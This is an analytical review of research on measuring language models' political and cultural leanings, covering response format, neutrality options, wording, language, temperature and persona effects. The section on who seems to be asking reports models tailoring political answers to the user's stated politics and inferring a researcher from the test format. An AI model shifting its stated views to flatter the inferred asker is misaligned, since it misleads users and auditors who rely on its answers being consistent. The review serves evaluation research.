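Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) argue in *Break the Checkbox* that closed questionnaires understate cultural alignment. They gave five models ten questions from the World Values Survey in four forms: the original options, the options reversed, an open question that told the model to take a clear stance, and an open question that invited it to "feel free to express yourself". In every form, the model played a married, well-educated man of 52 from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. GPT-4o converted the open answers into survey options, and in a sample of 200 its conversions matched human ones about 96% of the time.

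Kabir and colleagues count how often each form gave a model its best score, and the best form was usually an open one. But this count favours open answers, because it includes two open forms and only one standard closed form. Averages are more informative, so the table gives the mean of the five models' scores in English, calculated from the published results. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and near misses earn partial credit.

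| Country | Original options | Reversed options | Open, clear stance | Open, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 69 | 71 | 60 | 72 |
| Bangladesh | 73 | 73 | 78 | 72 |
| United States | 59 | 55 | 69 | 67 |

Only the match with American opinions improved clearly in both open forms. For Germany, the open question that required a stance gave the worst result of the four. Each model's score rests on ten questions, so one answer can move it by up to 10 points.

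Kabir and colleagues also used Hofstede's survey, where English prompts again gave better matches for the United States in open form. The average correlation with the country's real profile was 0.75 in the unconstrained form and 0.35 with the original options. The average stayed at about 0.38 for Bangladesh and near or below zero for Germany. Kabir and colleagues stress that only open forms produced statistically significant correlations, but only three of the 60 correlations in English were significant, about as many as chance would produce.

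The wording changed along with the format. The closed question asked how justifiable abortion is from 1 to 10, while the open one asked for an opinion on the claim that "abortion is always justifiable". For Hofstede's survey, the closed form asked what mattered to the persona, and the open form asked about a claim concerning Germans in general. This open form is closer to asking what the model knows about Germany.

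Every open answer for Bangladesh fitted one of the options, but up to 7% of those for the United States and up to 5.25% of those for Germany fitted none. Many of these answers were about God or abortion, and said, for instance, that faith is a private matter. Kabir and colleagues interpret them as an accurate reflection of secular, individualist societies. The absence of such answers for the Philippines, whose values are closer to those of Bangladesh, fits this interpretation. The same pattern would also appear if the model were less likely to drop its usual caution when answering as a Westerner.

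Survey respondents chose from fixed options, so an open-ended test compares a model's prose with people's multiple-choice answers. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, varied the format and kept everything else as constant as they could. They gave three small models 158 gender-related questions from American polls as multiple choice, agreement ratings and open questions, and ran a separate test of gender stereotypes in the same three formats. The format changed the results enough to reverse some rankings. Each format also produced its own behaviour, such as refusals in free text. The rating format asked about each option separately, so a model could agree both that men are better at something and that women are, which the original poll did not allow.

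Free writing is also a harder task than choosing. Pandey, Saha and Choudhury point out in *To Generate or Discriminate?* that a model has far more possible outputs when it writes, which makes it difficult to tell whether a poor result comes from bias or from the task's design.

Questionnaires and free-text responses may not measure the same thing. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) cites a comparison of models' answers to a 40-item values questionnaire with the values in their free-text responses to everyday situations. Across 14 comparisons, the median rank correlation within a model was 0.04, so a model's questionnaire answers barely predicted the values in its writing. *GYROval* therefore uses a single format for its own cultural test, a choice between two reasonable courses of action. The ranking of 20 models stayed broadly the same when the topic and the role varied. This makes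 the test useful for comparing models, but it can't show whether the ranking would hold in free text.

In *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook*, Lee, Yi and colleagues replace the questionnaire with a comparison of the values in texts written by models and by people from each culture. They argue that multiple-choice questions test what a model knows about values, not which values it expresses. Their method evaluates models and people in the same format, but it needs a suitable body of human writing for every culture, whereas a survey-based comparison needs only a table of percentages.

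## How large the format effect is beside other changes

Switching from multiple choice to free text usually changes the wording, the answer length and the scoring method, and often the temperature and the rule on neutral answers. Each of these can change a score on its own. The format effect is the difference that remains when researchers hold them constant. Answer length is the hardest to hold constant because free text is naturally longer, but researchers can cap it or compare short and long free-text answers.

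### Format and permission to stay neutral

Suppose a researcher gives a model the same statements in both formats, with and without permission to stay neutral, and records the share of left-coded answers. The numbers are invented.

| | Must take a side | May stay neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 70% | 50% |
| Free text | 55% | 40% |

Results from forced multiple choice (70%) and unconstrained free text (40%) differ by 30 points, but this comparison changes both the response format and whether the model may stay neutral. When only the format changes, the gap is 15 points if the model must take a side and 10 if it may stay neutral. The neutrality rule accounts for the remaining 15 or 20 points, depending on which change is made first. Neither split is more correct, so researchers should report both format effects.

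The other diagonal is just as misleading. Free text makes the model less left-wing in both columns, but it appears to make the model slightly more left-wing when forced free text (55%) is compared with multiple choice with a neutral option (50%).

Published studies differ in whether they let models stay neutral in each format. Wright and colleagues compared forced multiple choice with free-text answers in which models could stay neutral. Osman and colleagues did roughly the reverse, offering a neutral option in multiple choice and instructing models to express a clear opinion in free text. Röttger and colleagues pressed models to take a side in both formats. Because of these differences, the studies could reach different results even if format had the same effect in all of them.

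The share of left-coded answers can also fall because a model gives more neutral answers, without any move to the right. If the 50% in the top row comes with 20% right-coded and 30% neutral answers, then 71% of the answers that take a side are left-coded, almost the same as the 70% under forced choice. Readers can see this only if a study reports all three shares.

Merzlyakova and colleagues used agreement scales with 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 points. Going from two points to four only adds gradations, while going from four to five also adds a midpoint. A researcher who compares a four-point questionnaire with a five-point one could easily mistake the effect of the midpoint for an effect of finer gradations.

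### Variation within a prompt and between prompts

Even with the format fixed, a model's score varies, and Debevc and colleagues split that variation into two parts:

$$\text{Var}[C] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\text{Var}[C \mid s]\big] + \text{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s]\big)$$

Here $C$ is a coordinate on the PCT and $s$ is a prompt. The first term is the model's uncertainty about its answers under a fixed prompt, averaged over prompts. The second is how much the expected coordinate varies across prompts.

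Suppose a model's expected economic score is -2 under one prompt and -4 under another, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between runs of either. The first term, the variance between runs, is 1.5² = 2.25, and the second, the variance between prompts, is 1, so the total variance is 3.25. If a researcher runs only the first prompt 100 times, the average will settle close to -2, with a standard error of 0.15. Switching to the other prompt would still move the result by about two points, because repeating one prompt averages out only the variation between runs.

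To estimate both terms, Debevc and colleagues varied the language, the instruction, the introductory text, the order and labels of the options, and the wording of any persona. With a persona, these choices allow 134,400 combinations. They sampled 300 for each model and condition, chosen so that the settings of each factor appeared in planned proportions. This is enough to estimate the average effect of each factor, but not to find every interaction, such as whether one instruction matters more in Slovenian than in French.

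Language was among the largest influences, often moving coordinates by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. The wording of the instruction, the answer labels and the order of the options also mattered. For the larger models, compressing the model to save memory had the smallest effect.

### One changed phrase

Röttger and colleagues found much larger shifts between individual wordings. Mistral 7B scored (-3.6, -5.2) on the PCT when asked for its "perspective" on each statement, and (-6.0, -3.5) when asked how it "perceives" the statement, which is 2.4 points further left and 1.7 points less libertarian. GPT-3.5 scored (-1.5, -1.9) when asked how it perceives the statements, and (-3.2, -4.4) when told to state its opinion. Both shifts are larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the PCT website's chart for the 2020 election.

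Mistral scored as more left-wing with "perceives" than with the other wording, and GPT-3.5 scored as less left-wing, so no single correction for that word would work for both models.

These gaps are between the most distant pairs among ten wordings, so they overstate the error to expect from choosing one wording at random. In ten draws from a bell-shaped distribution, the highest and lowest are about three standard deviations apart on average. A gap of 2.4 points therefore suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.8, close to the upper end of the language effects. The table lists these results with the comparisons between response formats.

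| Change | Size in PCT points | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, Mistral 7B | 2.4 economic, 1.7 social | Gap between the most distant of ten wordings |
| Wording, GPT-3.5 | 1.7 economic, 2.5 social | Gap between the most distant of ten wordings |
| Language, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 | Often 0.5 to 0.8 | Typical shift across 14 languages |
| Reasoning mode on or off, Qwen 3 | 0.33 economic, 0.20 social | Average shift |
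| Direct classification or standard chat | 0.65 economic, 0.72 social | Average shift, 12 matched prompts per model |
| Direct classification or chat with reasoning | 1.91 economic, 1.54 social | Average shift, 12 matched prompts per model |

The first three rows measure spread and the last three measure shifts in one direction. Averaging over many wordings mostly cancels out the errors from wording, but it doesn't remove a shift caused by the format. So wording can matter as much as format for a score from a single prompt, but format is the bigger concern for a score averaged over hundreds of prompts.

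### How far language moves a score

Language effects can be much larger than 0.8 points in other models. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's economic scores in English and French differed by 4.8 points. They didn't vary the prompt as widely, so part of that gap may come from the particular wording in each language.

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence for free text, testing 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. For every combination, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. A small classifier learned to separate that model's "for" and "against" passages, then placed the neutral ones between them. This measures how balanced a neutral text is by the model's own standards, so it can't show whether the model is left-wing or right-wing.

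Language, mostly in combination with topic, explained 62% of the systematic variation in where the neutral texts fell. Topic explained 26% and the choice of model 12%. A language that moved the texts one way on gender could move them the other way on democracy, so here too a single correction per language would not work. All the models received the same translated phrases, so some of the language effect may come from the translations.

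However, systematic variation was only 12% of the total, so language accounted for about 7.5% of all variation. The other 88% came from differences among the ten neutral passages within a combination. Amayuelas and colleagues attribute this 88% to how the request was phrased, but their ten prompts also asked for different kinds of text and different aspects of the topic, such as the mitigation of climate change. Some of the 88% is probably also error in the classifier, which ranked a "for" passage above an "against" passage only 79% of the time.

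Alali and colleagues found that prompting could often change which side a model took. They tried direct questions, counterarguments, arguments for both sides, reversed questions and local languages. The model's stance stayed the same throughout in 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue (55%). Changing the language was the most effective way to alter it, and in disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to favour the side whose language the prompt used. Some of the changes may be random, since the test used three versions of each prompt and a temperature of 0.9.

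### Temperature moves uncertainty around

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model's answers repeatable, but they can still change with the wording of the prompt. Debevc and colleagues recalculated the scores of their four largest models at temperatures from 0 to 2 and found that the total variation stayed roughly flat. At lower temperatures, less of it came from uncertainty at a fixed prompt and more came from differences between prompts, because a small change in wording could switch the model's top choice. This shift was strong in the Qwen models and weak in the Gemma models. A temperature of zero could therefore make one model family look more sensitive to wording than another, when they differ mainly in how evenly they spread their probabilities.

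Röttger and colleagues used a temperature of zero, so the jumps they found between wordings might have been smaller if they had averaged over the models' answer probabilities.

The same trade-off complicates the result on free text. Amayuelas and colleagues reran their test at temperature zero, found the 88% almost unchanged, and concluded that it came from the prompts and not from random sampling. But the total would also have stayed the same if prompt sensitivity had replaced sampling noise, as it did in the multiple-choice test. Running each prompt several times at the original temperature of 0.7 would separate the effect of the prompts from that of sampling.

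Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, gave four small models the test under ten prompts, with two values each for temperature and two other text-generation settings. Temperature made no significant difference to any model's scores, while the wording of the prompt strongly affected economic scores. This is compatible with the findings of Debevc and colleagues, because average scores can stay the same while the source of the variation changes. The analysis could also have missed a modest effect of temperature, because it examined one setting at a time and counted the variation between prompts as noise.

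Temperature matters more directly when researchers calculate scores from probabilities. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) warns that such scores usually change with the temperature, and also when the software discards unlikely tokens. For example, the economic item from earlier, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, added 0.148 points to the coordinate. A temperature of 0.5 squares those probabilities and rescales them to about 0.03, 0.13, 0.53 and 0.30, which raises the item's contribution to 0.222. If all 18 economic items moved by the same amount in the same direction, the score would change by 1.3 points, twice the average economic gap between direct classification and standard chat.

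### Who seems to be asking

The largest shifts come from a sentence about the person asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the PCT, on a political quiz from the Pew Research Center, and on 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. They kept the questions and options identical and changed only an introductory sentence. For the survey questions, they measured whether a model's answers were closer to those of real Democrats or real Republicans.

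| Introduction | Questions on which the answers were closer to Democrats (range across models) |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of no introduction |
| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" | 14–43% |

The Republican introduction lowered the share by 28 to 62 points, while the Democratic one raised it by 10 to 17. The increase was smaller partly because a share that starts above 70% can rise by less than 30 points. On the PCT, GPT-5's average answer moved from -1.07 to +0.47 on a scale from -2 (left) to +2 (right), and five of the six models crossed the midpoint. Three more runs of the survey questions at a temperature of 1 and one at zero gave the same pattern, so random sampling doesn't explain it.

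A model could take the wording "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like a conservative, which would make it a persona prompt. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift, but they also tried a less ambiguous introduction, in which the user claimed to be a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The answers again moved right, though by less.

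Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found similar shifts when they gave models a short biography of the user. On their five-point scale, answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points in six open-weight models and by 0.61 and 0.68 in two commercial ones. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect. There is therefore good evidence that models adjust to the user's stated politics, although the exact size of the adjustment depends on how the user states them.

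This matters for comparisons of format because a model can infer who is asking from the format. When Törnberg and Schimmel had the models describe the likely asker of a question that came with no introduction, 94% of the descriptions named a researcher, pollster or similar figure, and 91% cited the multiple-choice format as a reason. A request for a blog post may suggest someone else. These descriptions don't prove that the guess affected the models' answers, but a researcher could test that by stating the same asker in both formats. If the gap between formats shrank, the guess would explain part of it. Both experiments on the asker's politics used only multiple choice, so they didn't test this.

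### Which comparisons are controlled

None of the political comparisons in the table isolates the response format. The last row, on gender, comes closest.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Also changed |
|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues, multiple choice and free text | Statements, temperature, pressure to take some side | Writing task, strength of the pressure, scoring |
| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, multiple choice and free text | Topics, direction of the slant | What some questions asked, scoring |
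| Debevc and colleagues, direct classification and chat | Statements, 12 prompts per model, scoring | Sampling of text, which only chat involves |
| Debevc and colleagues, reasoning on and off | Prompts, scoring | Temperature, treatment of unlikely tokens, length limit |
| Merzlyakova and colleagues, three formats | Question content, temperature, number of runs | Whether the model judged the options together or one at a time, scoring |

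Merzlyakova and colleagues asked every question ten times in each version at a temperature of 0.7, and shuffled the multiple-choice options. For free-text answers, they also compared telling models to explain their answers with telling them not to, which partly separates the effect of writing more from the effect of having no options. But the effects they found may not be the same size in larger models or for party politics.

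The comparison of reasoning modes would be the easiest to fix. Debevc and colleagues call for a study that keeps the prompts and sampling settings identical and changes only the reasoning mode.

A controlled test of multiple choice against free text needs more:

- It should fill all four cells of the two-by-two table, so that the neutrality rule can't pass for an effect of format.
- Every statement, wording and stated asker should appear in both formats, along with reversed statements to catch a habit of agreeing or disagreeing.
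- The temperature and other sampling settings should match, and each prompt should run several times.
- Both kinds of answer should end up with the same labels, such as "agree", "disagree" and "neither". People should check the judge's labels separately for each model.

The number of matched prompts determines how small an effect the study can detect. Suppose the gap between formats varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 12 pairs, the standard error is 0.43 points, which is too large to reliably detect an effect of 0.33 points. About 160 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Adding prompts makes the result more precise only for the models in the study, so a claim about language models in general also requires more models.

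Some researchers filter out unstable answers first. Ceron and colleagues generated 30 answers to each prompt and tested every statement with paraphrases, a negated version, an opposite version and the answer labels swapped. They scored only the statements on which a model's position stayed consistent across all these tests. This rule is sensible for deciding whether a model has a position at all, but in a comparison of formats it would probably make the effect look too small, because it removes the statements on which the model changes its answer most easily. A study that filters should therefore also report the unfiltered result.

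Readers need the exact prompts, the model version and the sampling settings to judge a published score. They also need the number of neutral, refused and unusable answers, and separate figures for the variation between runs and between prompts. Törnberg and Schimmel would add to this list how far the score moves when the asker's identity changes. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models the way people are likely to use them, and limiting claims to the setting tested. "This model leans left" would then become something like "in English multiple choice with no neutral option, averaged over 300 prompts, this model scored -2.7 on the economic axis, with a standard deviation of 0.8 between prompts".

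## Whether one political leaning lies behind all the formats

Anyone who says that a model "leans left" without naming a response format assumes that a single leaning lies behind all its scores. The argument for this assumption is that the model has a stable tendency to favour one side on political questions, that each format measures this tendency with some error, and that averaging over many formats removes the error. The argument fails if the tendency doesn't exist, if the formats measure different things, or if their errors don't cancel.

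### Evidence for a stable disposition

Different tests tend to place models on the left. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models three online questionnaires (the PCT, 8Values and SapplyValues) ten times each. On the PCT, 25 of the 26 scored in the libertarian-left quadrant, and the exception, Cohere's Command R, was also left of centre on economics. In the free-text role-play scenarios of Khetan and Khetan, seven of eight models also leaned left. The eighth, Grok, averaged -7.8 on a scale from -100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal), but its scores varied so much between scenarios that its conservative average could be due to chance.

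Rewording the question changed little in the questionnaire study. Seven models answered under ten wordings taken from Röttger and colleagues. Differences between models accounted for 97% of the variance in economic scores on the PCT, and wording for about 0.5%. A model's economic score had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.4 points across wordings, compared with roughly 0.8 for Mistral 7B in the earlier experiment, so newer models may be more consistent. However, every prompt required the same short answer code, so the study shows stability only within one format.

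Debevc and colleagues found that larger Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models also lean left more consistently from item to item. If the lean came only from misreading the questions, it should shrink as models get better at reading them.

Much of this default probably comes from instruction tuning. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* put questions from a large American election survey to the base and tuned versions of three models, with the answer options in both orders. The base versions were mostly near the political centre, with a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers. All three tuned versions were further left, close to self-described strong Democrats, and about as consistent as strong partisans. Sakhawat and colleagues also report a leftward economic shift after tuning in two Llama 3 models. This is weaker evidence because the base versions scored about (-0.6, -4.6) and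 (-0.5, -4.3) on the PCT, close to where a model could land by always picking the same extreme option.

Training on one topic can move answers on many others, which would make sense if the answers had a common source. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* trained GPT-4.1 on 200 dry, factually defensible answers about economics, written from either a right-wing or a left-wing standpoint. The model's answers on criminal justice, the environment and everyday topics such as holiday planning moved in the same direction. The effect also held in forced-choice tests that needed no judge model.

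At the extremes, the direction was less clear. On prompts meant to draw out hard-left views, the right-trained model's score for extreme content rose from 0.11 to 0.31, about as much as it rose on hard-right prompts (from 0.09 to 0.28). Some of the change may therefore come from the model going along more readily with leading questions. Kamal and colleagues also found a less consistent pattern than a shared leaning would predict. In about 3,000 PCT tests on models trained further on eight datasets, the extra training changed the scores, but the type of dataset made no significant difference.

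On balance, most of the assistants tested favour left-coded answers by default. The direction of this lean does not show whether the different scores measure one underlying quantity.

### Whether the formats measure the same thing

Two tests of the same trait should rank models in a similar order. For economics, Sakhawat and colleagues report correlations of 0.92 between the PCT and 8Values and 0.91 between the PCT and SapplyValues. These figures appear to come from the seven models that answered under ten wordings. Six of those scored between -2.5 and -6.3, while Grok 4.1 Fast scored +3.0, and a single outlier can raise a correlation a great deal. Across the published averages for all 26 models, the PCT's correlations are about 0.7 with 8Values and 0.5 with SapplyValues, so the economic scales clearly overlap but are not interchangeable.

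The social scales agree even less. SapplyValues separates attitudes to authority from cultural progressivism, which the PCT combines in its libertarian–authoritarian axis. Across the 26 models, the PCT's social score had almost no correlation with the authority scale (0.05) and a fairly strong one with progressivism (absolute value 0.64). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored -7.8 on the PCT's social axis, which is strongly libertarian, and +1.3 on the SapplyValues authority scale, which is slightly authoritarian. Both scores came from agree-or-disagree statements in nearly the same format. If two questionnaires can define "authoritarian" differently, a questionnaire and a free-text task can also give different results without either being wrong.

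The most direct test of whether questionnaires and free text measure the same trait concerns values and personality. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave eight open models two questionnaires on values and two on personality. They also took 104 questions that people had asked chatbots or advice columns, each with five ready-made replies that earlier research had linked to particular values and traits, and calculated the probability each model assigned to each reply.

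| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two values questionnaires | 0.74 |
| Values questionnaires and probable replies | 0.28 to 0.31 |
| Two personality questionnaires | 0.77 |
| Personality questionnaires and probable replies | 0.11 to 0.26 |

The models' questionnaire results agreed well with each other but poorly with the results from the replies. Human participants' questionnaire results, however, predicted which replies they found closest to their own thinking, so the choice of replies is unlikely to fully explain the weak agreement in the models.

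Song and colleagues suggest that models answer questionnaires consistently because the items make it obvious which value they test, so a model can recognise the value and give the socially desirable answer each time. When they rewrote the items to hide their purpose, the models' answers became less consistent. The purpose of PCT statements is often just as obvious, which could make a model seem more politically consistent than it is, although the study included no political test.

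Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. For values, the correlation between the questionnaire and the replies was as high as 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B and slightly negative for one of the Qwen 3 models. Each correlation compares the order of only ten values or five traits, so individual results are noisy. The replies were also fixed in advance, and a model writing freely might produce different ones.

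Political results from multiple choice and free text partly agree. Their correlation was 0.58 in one study, and their labels matched for 55% to 60% of posts in another. The results are therefore related, but they agree too little to be treated as repeated measurements of the same quantity.

### What averaging over formats removes

Suppose that a model does have a single leaning, $L$. Its score in format $f$ is then

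$$X_f = L + b_f + e$$

where $b_f$ is a shift that the format always causes and $e$ is random error, which changes from run to run. Repeating the test shrinks the average of $e$ towards zero. Averaging over formats gives $L$ plus the average of the shifts, which equals $L$ only if the shifts happen to cancel.

In an invented example, a model's expected economic score is -4 in multiple choice and -1 in free text. One team runs 300 multiple-choice prompts and 100 free-text prompts, and another does the reverse.

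| Team | Multiple choice | Free text | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300 prompts | 100 prompts | (3 × -4 + 1 × -1) / 4 = -3.25 |
| Second | 100 prompts | 300 prompts | (1 × -4 + 3 × -1) / 4 = -1.75 |

If scores within each format have a standard deviation of 1.5, each team's average has a standard error of 0.075. Both averages are very precise, but they differ by 1.5 points because each team measured a different mixture of formats. Weighting the formats equally gives an average of -2.5, which doesn't match the model's score in either format.

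More data can't show which number is the model's underlying leaning, $L$. The results are equally consistent with a leaning of -4 that free text shifts by +3, a leaning of -1 that multiple choice shifts by -3, and any value in between. Researchers have no measure of a model's politics that is independent of response format, so they can't choose among these.

Averaging works when researchers know that the errors are opposite, as when they reverse a list of options to offset option-order bias. Multiple choice and free text are not symmetrical in this way.

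The gaps between models, and even their ranking, can depend on the format, because a change of format may not shift every model's score by the same amount. For example, switching on reasoning did not move the social scores of all four Qwen 3 models in the same direction.

An average can still be useful if its weights come from actual use. If 80% of the political requests to a product call for free text and 20% for a choice, the invented model's average is 0.8 × -1 + 0.2 × -4 = -1.6. This is the average leaning of the answers users receive, and it would change if the mix of requests changed.

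### A family of response distributions

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* describes a model as having a family of response distributions, one for each combination of role, instructions and other settings, rather than a single hidden leaning. In the notation above, this leaves only $X$ under stated conditions, with no $L$ to which the format adds a shift.

In the paper, 43 models voted as members of Congress on 1,221 bills, ruled as Supreme Court justices on 1,749 cases, and answered 46 survey questions as voters. The paper then placed them on the same scales as real legislators, justices and voters. The models spanned nearly the whole gap between the two parties as legislators, but were all on the Democratic side as voters. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models as a legislator and among the most liberal as a voter, further left than the average strong Democrat.

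Each role came with its own questions, so these differences may come from the questions rather than the role. When only the instructions changed and the survey questions stayed the same, answers were fairly stable. For 33 models, dropping the instruction to pretend to be a voter gave answers that agreed with the originals at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.7. Rewording the instruction gave the same figure. For a model that supports half of the policies, a kappa of 0.7 means giving the same answer about 85% of the time. Several models refused when asked to answer "as an LLM", but the rest still agreed with their original answers at a kappa above 0.6. All of these answers were single words, so the check doesn't cover free text.

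Models' answers vary much more when the prompt supplies a character. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) had seven open models take the PCT as 200,000 invented people. The answers of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters covered 14% to 35% of the compass, and those of the largest models covered up to 49%. Bernardelle and colleagues therefore treat measured ideology as a product of the interaction rather than a fixed property of the model. Larger models also have more consistent defaults, so the default can become clearer while the range widens. A single underlying leaning explains the clear default more easily than the wide range.

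The persona a model shows by default still deserves special attention, because developers train it and most users never assign a role. Röttger and colleagues place the models they tested somewhere between one stable persona and a mixture of many. On some propositions the models gave the same opinion under every prompt, and on others the answers looked more like draws from a range of opinions. Training on human preferences is meant to establish a default persona, so testing it measures something meaningful, even if the model has a consistent default on only some questions.

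This is why they advise making local claims, limited to the setting tested. But a local claim doesn't help a developer who wants to know how a model will behave in a new product, and nobody can test every use in advance. General claims are worth making when tests in several formats support them. For many current assistants, such tests support the claim that the model usually favours left-coded answers by default, but not that it has an economic score of -3, because the score changes with the procedure.

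### Whether questionnaire scores predict other behaviour

If a questionnaire measures a general leaning, its scores should help predict what a model does elsewhere. Sakhawat and colleagues tested this by having 26 models rate the political slant of 1,063 news articles from -3 (far left) to +3 (far right). They compared the ratings with labels from the website Ground News, then checked whether the models' questionnaire scores predicted their rating errors.

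None of the links was statistically significant. The PCT's economic score had no visible relationship with errors on right-leaning articles (p = 0.855). The link closest to significance was between progressivism and the difference between a model's errors on far-right and far-left articles (p = 0.066). Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that questionnaire answers and analytical tasks may reflect different layers of a model's behaviour.

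The design could easily have missed a real link:

- With 26 models, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.5 or stronger.
- All 26 models scored left of centre on the PCT's economic axis, so the study couldn't compare left-wing models with right-wing ones.
- The far-left category contains 78 ratings, which is just three articles rated by 26 models. One of the three outcomes tested depends on them.
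- Ground News labels outlets, not articles. A neutral report in a right-wing newspaper counts as right-wing, and a model that calls it neutral gets an error.

On average, the models placed articles 0.26 points further left than their labels. This is evidence against the simple idea that a left-wing model places everything too far right.

*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) compares two tasks, neither of which is a questionnaire. Nine models labelled 12,000 news articles as left, centre or right. The articles were split equally among the three categories, so random guessing would label 33.3% correctly. The models also summarised 1,000 other articles under four instructions: faithful, centrist, left-slanted and right-slanted. Gemini 3 Pro judged the slant of every summary. The table shows results for six of the nine models.

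| Model | Articles labelled correctly | Left-slanted summaries judged left | Right-slanted summaries judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.0% | 84.5% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Grok 4 | 42.9% | 95.3% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 39.6% | 11.8% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.3% | 51.9% | 32.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 33.5% | 72.4% | 17.0% |

A model's ability to recognise political slant is a poor guide to its ability to write slanted text. Ministral labelled articles no better than chance but wrote recognisably left-wing summaries on request. Qwen was better at labelling but rarely produced a slant that the judge could detect. Grok was the best at writing slanted text, though not at recognising it.

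Kennedy and colleagues stress that most models drifted towards the centre in both tasks. They suggest that cautious safety training causes this, but they didn't compare models with and without such training. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, could also account for part of the drift. It was one of the nine models tested, and like the other commercial ones it called too many articles "centre". If it did the same when judging summaries, they would look more centrist than they are.

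Labelling tests whether a model can recognise slant, and requesting a left-slanted summary tests whether it can follow an instruction, so neither task measures a default leaning. The faithful summaries come closest to showing default behaviour. The judge's label for them matched the source's label about 40% of the time, but this match rate doesn't show whether the rest drifted left or right.

Debevc and colleagues had eight models judge whether 13,320 texts were hate speech against one of ten groups, first by default and then in roles meant to change their politics. Roles that moved the larger models by several points on the compass had a modest effect on these judgments. The choice of role and its wording each accounted for a standard deviation of at most 0.13 in the probability of "hate speech", which is still enough to change the label of a borderline text.

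Accuracy varied by target group. Given one hateful and one harmless text, the models would on average rate the hateful one higher 69% of the time when the target was LGBTQ+ people, and 57% of the time when it was women. Debevc and colleagues compare this gap with the effect of the assigned roles, but the two are in different units, so the comparison can't show which matters more. They leave the correlation between default PCT scores and hate-speech detection to later work, so their result concerns assigned roles, which may behave differently from a leaning acquired in training. In earlier work they cite, Feng and colleagues traced political bias from training text into hate-speech and misinformation detectors.

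A defender of the single leaning can answer that it doesn't have to affect every task. A person with strong political views may still sort articles by a rulebook as anyone else would. Labelling tasks have an expected answer, so they leave little room for preference, much less than an open request for policy advice does. On this view, one should expect a weak effect on hate-speech labels.

Another experiment by Debevc and colleagues fits that reply. The models judged whether each of 30 debate topics had a positive or negative label, a task where a model given a political role can easily answer with that role's opinion instead. Political roles lowered accuracy by about 9 to 12 percentage points, and a centrist role lowered it by less than 3. With only 30 topics, the result is suggestive at best, but it agrees with the idea that politics affects answers more when the task leaves room for opinion.

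The reply is reasonable, but it defends the idea of a single leaning by limiting where that leaning applies. Anyone who makes this defence has to say in advance which tasks the leaning should affect. Otherwise they can explain away any failed prediction by saying that the leaning doesn't affect that task. A good test would give many models a questionnaire and then a range of tasks, from strict labelling to free advice, and check whether the questionnaire scores predict behaviour better as the tasks become more open. It would need models from both sides of the scale, including some that researchers had trained to lean right.

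### Which format suits which question

Until such a test exists, the safest choice is the format closest to the behaviour in question.

| What the researcher wants to know | Suitable procedure |
|---|---|
| What the model picks when software demands an option | Forced choice with generated labels, in several option orders |
| How small changes in wording or training affect its choices | Direct classification with option probabilities, over many prompts |
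| What it decides after reasoning | Reasoning followed by a choice, with the settings that users have |
| Whether it states a political view when a user asks | An open question, with refusals and neutral answers counted separately |
| Whether its writing favours one side | Free text from realistic requests, scored by a judge that people have checked |
| What a human group thinks | Stated percentages for the group, compared with a real survey |
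| Whether politics affects its work on another task | The task itself, with matched left-wing and right-wing material |

Direct classification is the best of these formats for detecting small changes, because it is easy to repeat and needs no judge, but it is the weakest for learning what users will read. A developer could use it to compare two versions of a model every week, and test free text before each release. If the weekly score changes but the free-text results don't, the developer has learned something about the questionnaire and has no reason yet to tell users that the model's politics have changed.
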